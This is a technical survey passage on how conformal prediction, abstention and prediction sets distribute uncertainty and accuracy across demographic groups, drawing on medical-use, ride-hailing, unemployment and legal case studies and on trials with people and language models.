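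The reply is right about what the clinic should know, but the clinic can't tell from the width alone what to do. Once a group has about 50 calibration cases, the small calibration sample adds little width, roughly 5% in the exponential example. If new patients have 50 calibration cases and intervals three times as wide as everyone else's, almost all of the extra width comes from larger prediction errors, whether the cause is too few training examples, thin records or noise. More calibration cases would make the coverage more reliable but leave the intervals about as wide.

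## Evidence from health care, ride-hailing and job services

The noise in data on how people use services varies so much from person to person that it is especially hard to tell why one group's intervals are wider than another's.

### Why the spread grows with use

Most people use few services in a year, while a small number use many. The Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, in which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) asks households about their health care, shows this clearly. About 13% of people had no health spending in 2018. AHRQ reports that in 2022 the top 1% of spenders accounted for 21.7% of all spending and the bottom half for less than 3%. KFF's *How Do Health Expenditures Vary Across the Population?* (2026) reports that the top 5% spent an average of $72,918 in 2023.

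Visits are just as unevenly distributed. AIF 360, a software toolkit for measuring bias in models, turns the survey into a prediction task by scoring each person by the total of their office, outpatient, emergency and home health visits and their nights in hospital. The average score is roughly 10, but only about 17% of people reach 10.

The spread also grows with the average. If a patient's visits happened independently and at a steady rate, their variance would equal their mean, so the standard deviation would be 1.4 for someone who averages 2 visits and 5.5 for someone who averages 30. The real spread is larger because people with identical records have different underlying rates. If those rates typically differ from their average by 50%, the standard deviations become 1.7 and 16. Hospital nights add more spread, since a single admission can raise the score by ten.

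### Predicting medical use

Romano and colleagues predicted such a score for their 9,640 non-white and 6,016 white people from features such as age, insurance and health status. Because the raw score is so skewed, they predicted the natural logarithm of one plus the score. Adding one keeps people with a score of 0 in the data, since zero has no logarithm. Equal distances on this scale stand for equal ratios, so an interval of fixed width covers a small range of scores for light users and a large one for heavy users. This suits data whose spread grows in proportion to the typical value.

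After group-wise calibration, the average interval for non-white people is 2.738 wide on the log scale, which could run from a score of 0 to 14, or from 3 to 61. The average for white people is 3.150 wide, which could run from 0 to 22, or from 3 to 92. A 15% difference in width on the log scale is therefore a difference of about 50% in the score. Even intervals with the right coverage are too wide to plan one person's care around.

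Before building any intervals, Romano and colleagues measured an ordinary neural network's errors on people outside its training data. Its prediction was at or above the true value for 51% of non-white people and 45% of white people. The middle 90% of errors ran from −1.04 to 1.59 for non-white people and from −1.25 to 1.83 for white people. The network therefore tended to predict slightly too low for white people, and its errors for them also extended further in both directions, so a single margin of error for everyone would cover white people less often.

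The results below are averages over 40 random splits of the data, with a coverage target of 90%.

| Method | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Width, non-white | Width, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal, one threshold | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.907 | 2.907 |
| Ordinary, group thresholds, separate models | 90.3% | 90.1% | 2.764 | 3.182 |
| Ordinary, group thresholds, shared model | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.738 | 3.150 |
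| Quantile regression, one threshold | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.530 | 3.081 |
| Quantile regression, group thresholds, separate models | 90.4% | 90.0% | 2.567 | 3.203 |
| Quantile regression, group thresholds, shared model | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.527 | 3.102 |

With a shared model and group thresholds, quantile regression shortened non-white people's intervals by 8% and white people's by less than 2%. An ordinary conformal margin must be wide enough for people who are hard to predict, so it is too wide for people who are easy to predict. For someone with a predicted score near zero, part of the interval lies below zero, where no score can fall. Quantile regression can give such people narrow intervals. Many of them were probably non-white, because in one panel of the AIF 360 data non-white people were about half as likely as white people to score 10 or more.

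Quantile regression with a single threshold also came close to equal coverage, although this is not guaranteed. Its intervals were already wider for people who were harder to predict, so the threshold had less to correct.

The shared model probably gave shorter intervals than the separate models because it learned from more people. The researchers trained on 40% of the people in each split, so the model for non-white people learned from about 3,900 people, the model for white people from about 2,400, and the shared model from all 6,300. Race was one of the features, so the shared model could still treat the groups differently where the data supported it. White people's intervals shrank most under quantile regression, from an average width of 3.203 to 3.102. This method probably benefits more from extra data because it has to estimate the edges of the interval, and few people fall beyond them.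 For example, only about 120 of the 2,400 white people would lie above a correct upper edge.

### Group size or noise

White people were the smaller group because the survey takes its households from another national survey that, according to AHRQ, deliberately sampled extra Black, Hispanic and Asian households. AIF 360 also counts only non-Hispanic white people as white.

Because of the same design, the coverage figures describe only the people in the sample, and AHRQ says that users must weight the data to get national estimates. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) found conformal intervals that ignored the survey's design and weights tended to contain the true value more often than their target rate.

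There is decent evidence that white people's use of medical care varies more than other groups'. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that white adults had the highest median spending in 2009 and 2016, and Hispanic adults the lowest. AHRQ's *Healthcare Expenditures Among People With High Expenses* notes that non-Hispanic white people, and people aged 65 and over, made up a disproportionate share of those with above-median spending in 2022. Higher use brings more spread, although the log scale removes the part of that spread that grows in proportion to use.

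*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) examined three panels of the survey and found that white people's scores had a longer upper tail. Prediction sets built only from non-white people's data did not cover that tail. Sets built only from white people's data came close to the target but were extremely wide. The paper conjectures that skewed data made the underlying models unreliable.

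If that conjecture is right, the effects of noise and sample size are hard to separate, because a noisier group needs more examples to reach the same model uncertainty. For a simple average, doubling the noise variance doubles the number of cases needed. Group size could also matter directly. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) uses a method that relies on the observation that coverage is typically better for kinds of cases that are better represented in the data.

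Romano and colleagues didn't run the experiment that would separate the two explanations. Researchers could set aside a fixed test set from each group, draw random training samples of 300, 600, 1,200 and 2,400 people from the rest, and train a separate model on each sample, repeating each draw perhaps 50 times. If group size were the whole explanation, the groups' errors would match at equal sample sizes, and cutting the non-white group to 2,400 people would raise its error to the white group's level. If the white group's error stayed higher at every size and the two learning curves flattened at different levels, the cause would be noise, or features that suit white people less well. A second round should use a shared model, which gave the shortest intervals.

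The published widths allow a rough guess at how much of the gap comes from having less data, if both groups have the same learning curve and interval width is proportional to the typical size of an error. With separate models and ordinary conformal intervals, white people's intervals were 15% wider, which corresponds to a squared error about 33% higher. The non-white group had 1.6 times as many training examples. If the removable part of the squared error falls with the square root of the sample size, having fewer examples could raise the error by at most 27%, which is less than the observed gap. If the removable part is inversely proportional to the sample size, it would have to make up more than half of the non-white group's error to explain the gap. That seems unlikely, because sharing one model, which gave each group thousands of extra examples, narrowed these intervals by only about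 1%. This isn't proof, because examples from another group help less than a group's own, but noise or missing features probably account for most of the gap.

The experiment should also split the non-white group, which combines people with quite different patterns of use. Some of the subgroups would be too small to say much about. AHRQ's *Precision Standards Guidelines for Reporting MEPS-HC Descriptive Statistics* advises against publishing averages based on fewer than 60 sampled people.

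### Neighbourhoods with few trips

A group can also be hard to predict because it has few events, even if its records cover a long period. In *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) divided Chicago into 175 one-kilometre squares. They used trip data from November 2018 to December 2019 to predict how many ride-hailing trips would start in each square in the next hour. More than half of the residents were Black in 73 of the squares.

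Black areas had far fewer trips, but each square had the same number of hourly examples, about 4,200 of them for training. If trips start independently, a square that averages 2 trips an hour has a standard deviation of 1.4, or 71% of its mean, while one that averages 50 has a standard deviation of 7.1, or 14%. Squares with few trips therefore have small errors in trips but large errors in percentage terms, whatever the model.

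| Model | Average error, all squares (trips) | Black areas | Other areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series method (ARIMA) | 7.16 | 1.36 | 11.31 |
| Neural network (Conv-LSTM) | 6.36 | 1.81 | 9.61 |
| Socially aware network (SA-Net) | 6.28 | 1.69 | 9.56 |

The ARIMA method predicts each square from its own past. The Conv-LSTM network learns one set of patterns for the whole city, including how demand spreads between neighbouring squares. Switching from ARIMA to the network reduced the error by 15% outside Black areas but raised it by 33% inside them. Overall accuracy improved, so a company that looked only at the citywide figure would have adopted the network. This resembles the pooling example, in which a shared estimate suited the larger group and moved away from the smaller one. Zheng and colleagues' SA-Net gives more weight to neighbouring squares with similar residents. It reduced the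 error in both kinds of area, but ARIMA was still more accurate in Black areas. Adding the residents' characteristics to the Conv-LSTM as extra inputs made it slightly worse.

The same comparison by income covered 90 low-income and 85 high-income squares. But the errors reported for those two groups don't average to the citywide error when weighted by those counts, so the comparison by race is more reliable.

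Zheng and colleagues also measured how far each forecast fell short of actual trips, as a percentage of those trips. The Conv-LSTM underestimated demand in Black areas by 35% on average and overestimated it elsewhere by 1%. They interpret the 35% as the chance that someone in a Black area who wanted a ride would not get one if the company sent out exactly as many cars as the model forecast.

They trace part of the problem to training on percentage errors, which pushes forecasts down where demand is low. For example, a quiet square might have 1 trip in half of its hours and 5 in the other half. Its average is 3, but the forecast with the smallest squared percentage error is 1.15, because guessing too high in a 1-trip hour produces a large percentage error. In a busy square that alternates between 41 and 45 trips, the best forecast by the same measure is 42.8, close to the average of 43.

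The percentage measure is also flawed because it leaves out hours without any trips. If trips start independently, a forecast that correctly matches a square's average counts as a 23% underestimate when that average is 1 trip an hour, and as a 15% overestimate when it is 2. So 35% is only a rough guide to how many riders would go without. The data also miss any request that no driver accepted, because they contain only trips that took place.

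To correct the imbalance, Zheng and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. They multiplied each square's percentage error by how far its share of Black residents was above or below average, summed the products over all squares and hours, and took the absolute value. The penalty is zero when the errors have no linear relationship with race. They also tried a version based on the share of low-income residents. The table shows the results with the heaviest penalty they used; a minus sign means the model overestimated demand.

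| Model and penalty | Shortfall, Black areas | Shortfall, other areas | Average error (trips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-LSTM, none | 35.0% | −1.1% | 6.36 |
| Conv-LSTM, race | 5.2% | −3.2% | 6.37 |
| Conv-LSTM, income | −3.0% | −3.2% | 6.30 |
| SA-Net, none | 23.5% | −3.7% | 6.28 |
| SA-Net, race | 12.4% | 1.2% | 6.23 |
| SA-Net, income | 18.2% | −2.5% | 6.26 |

The penalty removed most of the Conv-LSTM's shortfall with almost no loss of overall accuracy. It also made SA-Net's errors less clustered, so neighbouring squares were less likely to have shortfalls together. Oddly, the income penalty narrowed the Conv-LSTM's racial gap more than the race penalty did. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

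Zheng and colleagues don't report the average error in trips for Black areas after the correction, so the penalty may have raised the forecasts there without making them more accurate. Their models also give no measure of uncertainty. Adding a variance trained with the Gaussian likelihood loss would not have revealed the shortfall, because that loss treats a consistent error as noise. The company would have seen a wider range around a forecast that was still too low.

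### Smaller prediction sets and missed job seekers

Employment offices use predictive models to decide which job seekers need the most help. Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, studied how a developer's choices affect the uncertainty these models report for each group. They used German social-security records to predict whether a newly unemployed person would stay unemployed for at least a year. They trained on records up to 2014, calibrated one threshold for everyone on 86,692 cases from 2015 with a coverage target of 90%, and tested on 89,710 cases from 2016.

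They did this 900 times, once for every combination of three training sizes, three training periods, five types of model, five sets of features, two ways of scaling the features, and training data with or without non-Germans. In the yes-or-no task, the average prediction set contained 1.11 to 1.33 labels, so about 11% to 33% of people got both answers. In a harder version with three outcomes (under 6 months, 6 to 12 months, and longer), prediction sets averaged 1.90 to 2.27 labels.

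Median coverage across the 900 versions of the yes-or-no task was 91.2% overall, 91.0% for women and 91.1% for non-Germans, so checking sex and nationality separately would have shown no problem. But median coverage was 92.7% for non-German men and 88.6% for non-German women, so the sets missed the true outcome for 7.3% of these men and 11.4% of these women. Coverage for both groups also varied much more across versions than overall coverage did.

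The shortfall for non-German women is modest, but the models did not indicate it by returning larger sets. They usually returned both labels less often for non-German groups than for job seekers overall. Model uncertainty should be higher for a group with few examples, but these models reported less uncertainty for a small group and were wrong more often about the women in it.

Broden and colleagues then estimated how much each choice contributed. The figures below are changes relative to a logistic regression, a simple linear model, trained on 1,000 examples with rescaled features.

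| Choice | Average set size (labels) | Coverage of non-German women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 training examples | −0.041 | 0.0 |
| 25,000 training examples | −0.051 | +0.1 |
| Boosted decision trees | −0.051 | −2.0 |
| Random forest | −0.043 | −1.9 |
| Elastic net (a restrained linear model) | +0.027 | +1.6 |
| Features not rescaled | +0.047 | +2.8 |
| Non-Germans left out of training | +0.005 | +0.1 |

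Training on 25 times as much data made the prediction sets smaller but barely changed coverage for non-German women. Leaving non-Germans out of training barely changed it either. A shortage of training data is therefore unlikely to have caused the coverage gap, and so is a shortage of calibration data, since the threshold was based on tens of thousands of cases. The gap more probably arose because the predictor applied one threshold to groups with different score distributions.

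Decision-tree methods gave the smallest prediction sets on average but the worst coverage for non-German women. A developer who chose a model by set size would therefore have lost about 2 points of coverage for this group. The choice of scaling had an even larger effect, although developers usually treat it as routine preparation.

The estimates come from a regression on each choice separately, which explained 69% of the variation in set size and 62% in this group's coverage. Some choices also interact. When Broden and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other random seeds, the ranking of the choices for set size stayed much the same. They didn't test group-wise calibration. They also didn't measure each group's prediction error, so their results don't show whether non-German women also got less accurate predictions.

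### Missing records

Some of the apparent noise in service data comes from how people record use. AHRQ's *Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) Household Component (HC)* explains that interviewers began using a revised questionnaire in 2018 to help people report their care more fully, and that this probably contributed to the rise in recorded use after 2016. A model trained on the 2016 answers would tend to predict too little use for people interviewed in 2018, even if nobody's health care had changed. Its conformal intervals would also lose their coverage guarantee, because the old and new answers are not exchangeable.

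One recent clinical audit suggests that missing records make a model less reliable for poorer or rural patients. In *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI*, Anthonio, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) report that a model's uncertainty was 15.3% higher for patients of rural and primary care facilities than for patients of large hospitals. It was also 6.8% higher for patients of low socioeconomic status. They conclude that uncertainty can identify patients whom health care serves poorly.

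But all the patients were simulated, and the researchers built in the disadvantage. They left out medical images for 45% of rural patients and 10% of patients at large hospitals, and set the quality of poorer patients' records about 40% below that of richer patients' records. Real records do have gaps like these, as the Florida data on Medicaid patients showed, but the audit can't be used to measure how large they are or to identify whom they affect.

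The model's design also made the main result close to inevitable. The model combines health records, images and clinical text by adding up their precisions (one over the variance), and a missing source contributes almost nothing. With three equally precise sources, losing one raises the combined standard deviation by 22%. In the simulation, patients without images had a standard deviation 42% higher than patients with them. Anthonio and colleagues call this uncertainty epistemic, which usually means that more data could reduce it, but training on more patients without images would not replace the missing information.

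The model was more uncertain about rural patients, but it didn't make more mistakes on them. It was right for 85.5% of rural patients and 82.6% of large-hospital patients, a difference of about one standard error with roughly 300 patients in each group. The quarter of patients with the most uncertain predictions included 35.7% of the rural patients and 13.1% of the large-hospital patients.

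## Withholding uncertain predictions, or showing them to people

In Anthonio and colleagues' simulation, withholding the most uncertain predictions would have affected rural patients most. This might be fair if the remaining predictions were more accurate for everyone, but in experiments on abstention, some groups gain much less accuracy than others and a few get worse predictions than before, even though average accuracy usually rises.

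### Thresholds and margins

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) decides when a model should abstain by measuring the model's confidence as half the log-odds of its predicted answer. Confidence is 0 when the model gives that answer a probability of 50%, and 1 when the probability is about 88%. Papers on abstention use "coverage" to mean the share of cases a model answers, which is different from the coverage of intervals.

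The margin of a prediction is its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. A model that is 88% sure has a margin of 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong. With a threshold of 1, the model withholds every prediction with a margin between −1 and 1. Its accuracy on the rest is the share of margins above 1, divided by the share above 1 or below −1. So how withholding predictions affects a group depends on how many confident mistakes the model makes about that group.

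In this invented example, the clinic predicts whether each patient will come back within a year. The margins in each of three groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and only the mean differs between groups.

| Mean margin | Accuracy when answering everyone | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 | Share answered with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 77% | 91% | 44% |
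| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The gap between the first two groups grows from 17 points to 23, although accuracy rises for both. Accuracy for the third group falls by 8 points, because the model's confident answers about it are wrong even more often than its uncertain ones.

Jones and colleagues prove that raising the threshold increases the model's accuracy for a group if the model is right at least half the time when it answers everyone in that group, and lowers it if the model is right less than half the time. This holds for any symmetric distribution of margins that meets a fairly mild condition on its shape, such as the normal distribution.

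### Five datasets

Jones and colleagues tested abstention on photographs of faces (to predict hair colour), photographs of birds, online comments, chest X-rays and pairs of sentences. Each dataset has a cue that tends to accompany the right answer but isn't part of it. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, a common treatment. A model can learn to rely on the tube and then miss patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet. The researchers treated each combination of right answer and cue as a group.

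Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer cases. For the group that started with the lowest accuracy, it fell on the faces, while on the birds, comments and X-rays it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, the worst group's accuracy rose slowly. When the model answered only half of all cases, that group's accuracy had risen from 65% to 75%, and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. Abstention therefore cut the worst group's error rate by less than a third and the next-worst group's by nearly four-fifths.

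Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a benchmark that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but favours no group. In the clinic example, with equal numbers of patients in the first two groups, a threshold of 1 keeps 46% of all right answers and 23% of all wrong ones. If the model kept those shares in each group, accuracy for the second group would be 75% instead of 68%. The real models fell well short of this benchmark for the worst group.

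The benchmark is hard to beat. If two groups' margin distributions have the same shape and differ only by a shift, as in the clinic example, Jones and colleagues prove that abstention never does better than the benchmark for the worse group. More generally, abstention can beat the benchmark for a group with three times the error rate of the others only if that group has at least three times their density of borderline cases, which few groups are likely to have. Borderline cases are those where the model is close to 50%, so it abstains on them first.

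None of these groups is defined by social disadvantage, which limits how far the results apply to groups that are. Everyone in a group like "fluid but no tube" has the same correct answer, so a model that relies on the cue can be wrong about most of them. An ethnic or age group normally includes people with both outcomes, so a model would have to do worse than a coin toss to fall below 50% accuracy on it. For social groups, withholding uncertain predictions should therefore reduce accuracy less often than it produces a smaller gain. Jones and colleagues also didn't vary how many examples each group had.

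There is some evidence on social groups, including Mehta and colleagues' mixed results on skin lesions. When Rosenblatt and Witter let models abstain on a benchmark of US incomes, overall error fell, but outcomes were no more balanced between demographic groups. Methods that didn't abstain got the best results on five of six fairness measures.

### Training for the worst-off group

Because abstention tends to magnify existing gaps, Jones and colleagues tried to close the gaps first. They used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the group whose loss is currently largest, instead of the average loss over all examples as in ordinary training. If long-registered patients have an average loss of 0.2 and new patients 0.6, training focuses on reducing the loss for new patients until another group has the largest loss.

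When models trained this way answered everyone, their accuracy was much more similar across groups. When they abstained, accuracy rose both on average and for the worst group, at about the benchmark rate, though it fell slightly short on the bird and X-ray datasets. The groups' margin distributions were also more alike, although the training doesn't directly optimize for this.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, though not for the people the trained model later makes predictions about. Many datasets lack these labels. When a group has few examples, a flexible network can also lower the group's loss by memorising them, which may not improve its predictions for new members of the group.

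*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises confidence thresholds for their disparate impact on small subgroups. Its method instead withholds a prediction when the data contain enough evidence to reject both a definite yes and a definite no. This rule would presumably abstain less often for small groups, since a few cases rarely give enough evidence to reject either answer. Whether that is better for them depends on how good the predictions are.

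### Abstaining when a prediction set has two labels

A prediction set can also determine when a model abstains. In a yes-or-no task, the model gives its answer if the set contains one label, and refers the case to a person if it contains both. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applies this rule to heart disease, with a coverage target of 90%.

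With one threshold for everyone, coverage was 99% for people aged 18 to 39 and 82% for people aged 60 or over, who are at the highest risk. The model referred 58.6% of the older group to a clinician, compared with 3.5% of the younger group, yet 44% of its answers for the older people it didn't refer were still wrong.

Calibrating by group brought coverage to 90% in every group and raised the share of older people referred to 71.2%. But a set with both labels always counts as a hit, so all the misses come from sets with one label. Only 28.8% of older people's sets have one label and 10% of all their sets miss, so about 35% of their single answers are still wrong. The model was almost always right about the younger group, so to bring their coverage down to 90%, the procedure returned an empty set for 9.5% of them, leaving out even the more likely answer. Keeping the general threshold for the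 younger group and using group thresholds for everyone else worked better than either method alone, under every weighting of costs the researchers tried.

### Withholding numerical predictions

The obvious rule for numerical predictions is to withhold any whose predicted variance is above a threshold. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) predicted yearly medical charges for 1,000 people, 662 of them women, from five features such as age and body mass index. As the model withheld more predictions, its squared error fell for women and rose for men.

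They reproduce the effect in a constructed example, in which 90% of people belong to a majority and the model predicts everyone's mean perfectly. With one feature held at its midpoint, the noise variance for the majority rises from 0.05 to 0.20 as the other feature goes from 0 to 1, and for the minority it falls from 0.20 to 0.05. A model that doesn't know anyone's group can only report the average of the two variances, weighted by group size, which rises from 0.065 to 0.185. If it withholds the half of predictions with the larger reported variances, the majority's average squared error drops from 0.125 to 0.088, but the minority's rises from 0.125 to 0.163, because the withheld predictions include the minority's most predictable cases.

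More data in the same proportions wouldn't help. The model already has the right variance for the mixture, so the problem is the minority's small share of the data, not its small number of examples. The model would need to be given the group or a feature that reveals it, or to estimate its uncertainty from features that work the same way for both groups. In the constructed example, using only the other feature slightly increases overall error, but error then falls for both groups as the model withholds more predictions.

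Shah and colleagues propose that abstention should never raise any group's error, a requirement they call monotonic selective risk. They prove that a model meets it if people with the same internal representation have the same outcome mean and variance regardless of group. To approximate this condition, they train a separate predictor for each group on a shared representation and penalise the representation when a group's own predictor does better than another group's. The method needs group labels only during training.

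On the medical charges, the method reduced men's squared error, summarized over all levels of withholding, from 0.0442 to 0.0167 with one kind of network and from 0.0175 to 0.0120 with another. Women's error also fell. The 0.0442 figure varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0218, and a test set of 200 people would have contained only about 68 men. On crime rates in US communities, the method reduced the error for communities where at least 20% of residents were Black from 0.0345 to 0.0296, while the error for other communities rose from 0.0040 to 0.0045. The error for the communities with more Black residents was still more than six times the error for the others.

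### Withholding or flagging under UK law

When a lender's model withholds a prediction, someone still has to decide on the loan. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares withholding with a gentler design called selective friction, in which the loan officer always sees the prediction, but with a yellow flag if the model is uncertain. The paper examines how both designs would fare under UK law in two hypothetical systems, one for consumer credit and one for predicting whether offenders will reoffend.

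Both designs use the entropy of the predicted probability as the trigger. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it predicts 50%. A threshold of 0.9 would flag every applicant whose predicted chance of default is between 32% and 68%. Groups with thin or noisy credit records may fall in that range more often. Groups for whom the model's probabilities are miscalibrated may also do so, an error the lender could correct.

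Under the Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and it generally cannot be justified. Sargeant and colleagues think neither design would usually count. Courts have generally required a very close match between the criterion and the characteristic, and entropy also depends on factors such as data quality and model fit.

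Indirect discrimination is the greater risk. It occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Withholding predictions seems to meet the first part of this test, because people whose predictions the model withholds wait longer and their result depends more on which officer they get. Two applicants with similar creditworthiness might go through different processes only because the model had less data on one applicant's group.

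The lender could reply that withholding prevents mistakes, but it would have to show that unaided officers make fewer errors on these cases and that less harmful measures wouldn't work. Sargeant and colleagues list three such measures: recalibrating the model, setting thresholds by group, and flagging. Group thresholds may be hard to defend, though, because they openly treat applicants differently by race or sex, which again raises the question of direct discrimination.

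Flagging has the stronger legal case, because everyone goes through the same process and the officer keeps the information. But Sargeant and colleagues worry most about officers who see the flag and refuse a loan the model leaned towards approving. If officers do this more often with some groups, the flag hurts the people it was meant to protect. Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. They present this as evidence about lenders, although the research was on judges making bail decisions.

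The reoffending system differs in two ways. Judges normally decide without a model, so withholding a prediction only returns the case to the usual process. Public bodies also have an extra duty to consider how their work affects equality. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not checking whether its facial recognition software was biased, even though nobody had proved that it was. Sargeant and colleagues infer that a public body would probably breach the duty if it bought a risk tool without asking the supplier whether its probabilities were calibrated within each group.

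Warnings may also have little effect on judges. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores at sentencing if written warnings came with them, much like a yellow flag. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings made judges more sceptical, because judges have few ways to evaluate the tool and the score influences them once they have seen it.

UK data protection law gives organisations another incentive to involve people in name only. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, they can make most decisions by machine alone, provided they meet safeguards such as letting people contest the result. The safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. A firm that shows flagged predictions to an officer could claim this exemption even if the officer approves everything. To prevent that, Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging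 each flag and requiring officers to record why they agreed or disagreed.

This is a legal argument about imagined systems, and they are clear that flagging may not lead to better decisions. They leave to future research whether flags lead officers to override the model at different rates for different groups, and whether calibrating within groups would spread the flags more evenly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions might use uncertainty estimates to justify passing over people they would prefer not to serve, and both designs can serve as a pretext in this way.

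### Trials of prediction sets

A prediction set shows the officer which answers remain plausible, whereas a flag shows only that the model is unsure. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) provides evidence that people can use such sets well. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with some of the same authors, examines whether the sets help equally with every group of people being judged.

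The study had preregistered hypotheses and 600 participants recruited online, 200 for each of three tasks. In the first task, participants saw a photograph for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. In the second, they read a short biography and chose from 10 occupations. In the third, they listened to an actor's voice and chose from eight emotions. Groups were defined by the age of the people in the photographs and the gender of the people in the biographies and recordings.

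For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 participants to each of four conditions. Participants in one condition got no help. In the other three, they saw a prediction set with every item, made with either a single conformal threshold, group-wise calibration for equal coverage, or a non-conformal method that fixes the average set size. All three methods had a target coverage of 90%. After 20 practice items, each participant answered 50, for a total of 30,000 answers.

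The outcome was how much the sets raised each group's odds of a right answer, compared with no help. If the sets multiplied the odds by 1.5 for one group and 1.2 for another, the ratio between them is 1.25. A ratio of 1 means both groups benefited equally. The table gives the largest such ratio and the largest gaps between groups in coverage and set size.

| Task and type of set | Coverage gap (points) | Size gap (labels) | Ratio of benefits |
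|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, one threshold | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs, equal coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Photographs, fixed average size | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies, one threshold | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies, equal coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Biographies, fixed average size | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voices, one threshold | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Voices, equal coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
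| Voices, fixed average size | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

Equal coverage made the benefits more unequal than a single threshold did in all three tasks. Equal-coverage sets raised the odds of a right answer by 37% for photographs of younger people but lowered them by 9% for photographs of older people. Single-threshold sets raised the odds for older people by 8%, though neither result for older people was statistically significant. With the voices, single-threshold sets helped about equally with female and male actors (34% and 36%), while equal-coverage sets helped much more with female actors (43%) than with male actors (12%).

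Cresswell and colleagues attribute the unequal benefit to the size of the prediction sets. Group-wise calibration adds labels to the sets of the group that is hard to predict and removes labels from the other group's. Smaller sets help people more, and sets with one label help most, so the group that was already easy to predict gains more. In their data, the inequality in benefit rose with the gaps in set size and in how often groups got a single label, but showed no clear relation to the gap in coverage.

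The trials are better evidence against equal coverage than for equal set size, because none of the conditions was designed to equalise set size between groups. Within a task, a smaller gap in set size also didn't always come with more equal benefits. With the biographies, the fixed-average method had the smallest size gap, 0.01 labels, but the most unequal benefits. With the photographs, it had a larger size gap than the single threshold but more equal benefits.

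Chance accounts for some of this. In the two tasks with two groups, each condition collected about 1,250 answers per group. If about three-quarters of the answers were right, the ratio of benefits has a standard error of roughly 13%, so ratios of 1.01 and 1.12 are hard to tell apart. The ratio for the photographs is the largest of six comparisons among four age groups, and picking the largest biases it upwards, as Lum and colleagues showed for other measures of gaps. The comparison between equal coverage and a single threshold is more reliable because it went the same way all three times. If the two methods were no different, all three results would still agree one time in four, and one time in eight they would all go the way the researchers had predicted.

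### Language models in place of people

More evidence would help, but trials with people are expensive. In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the same three tasks to language models, which chose an answer with or without a prediction set. In the cheapest case, 60,000 answers cost about $1, while Cresswell and colleagues paid their participants about £1,500. The table compares the results, given as the percentage by which one group's benefit exceeded another's.

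| Task | People, one threshold | People, equal coverage | Language models, one threshold | Language models, equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26% | 51% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Biographies | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Voices | 1.0% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

The language models gave the same ranking as people every time, but the effect sizes differed considerably. For the models, the two methods hardly differed on the biographies, while on the voices the inequality under equal coverage was almost three times as large as for people. Liu and colleagues therefore propose language models as a cheap way to compare methods before a trial with people.

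Liu and colleagues added a fourth task, predicting US income brackets with race as the group, and three more kinds of prediction set. One gives each cluster of groups its own threshold. Another, called backward conformal prediction, limits the size of the sets and accepts a looser coverage guarantee. The third gives each cluster of similar labels its own threshold, without using anyone's group. The backward method had the most equal benefits on the photographs and biographies, but its sets were usually large and helped less. Label clustering did much better on the other two tasks and helped more on all four, so they prefer it.

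Across the methods, smaller gaps in set size went with more equal benefits in all four tasks, and smaller gaps in coverage went with less equal benefits. Each trend is based on only five methods per task. The methods that narrowed one gap tended to widen the other, so it is hard to tell from the data which gap matters. Liu and colleagues describe the relationship as a correlation and say that a causal test would need to control how much the models rely on the sets.

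Label clustering also can't remove the whole gap in set size between groups. Liu and colleagues show that this gap is at most the sum of three parts: differences between labels in the same cluster, differences between clusters, and differences between groups for the same label. Clustering mainly affects the first two, but the third was generally the largest in the voice task. The third part would include the larger sets that a group gets because its members' records contain little data or because the model was trained on few of its members.

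### Equal coverage or equal set size

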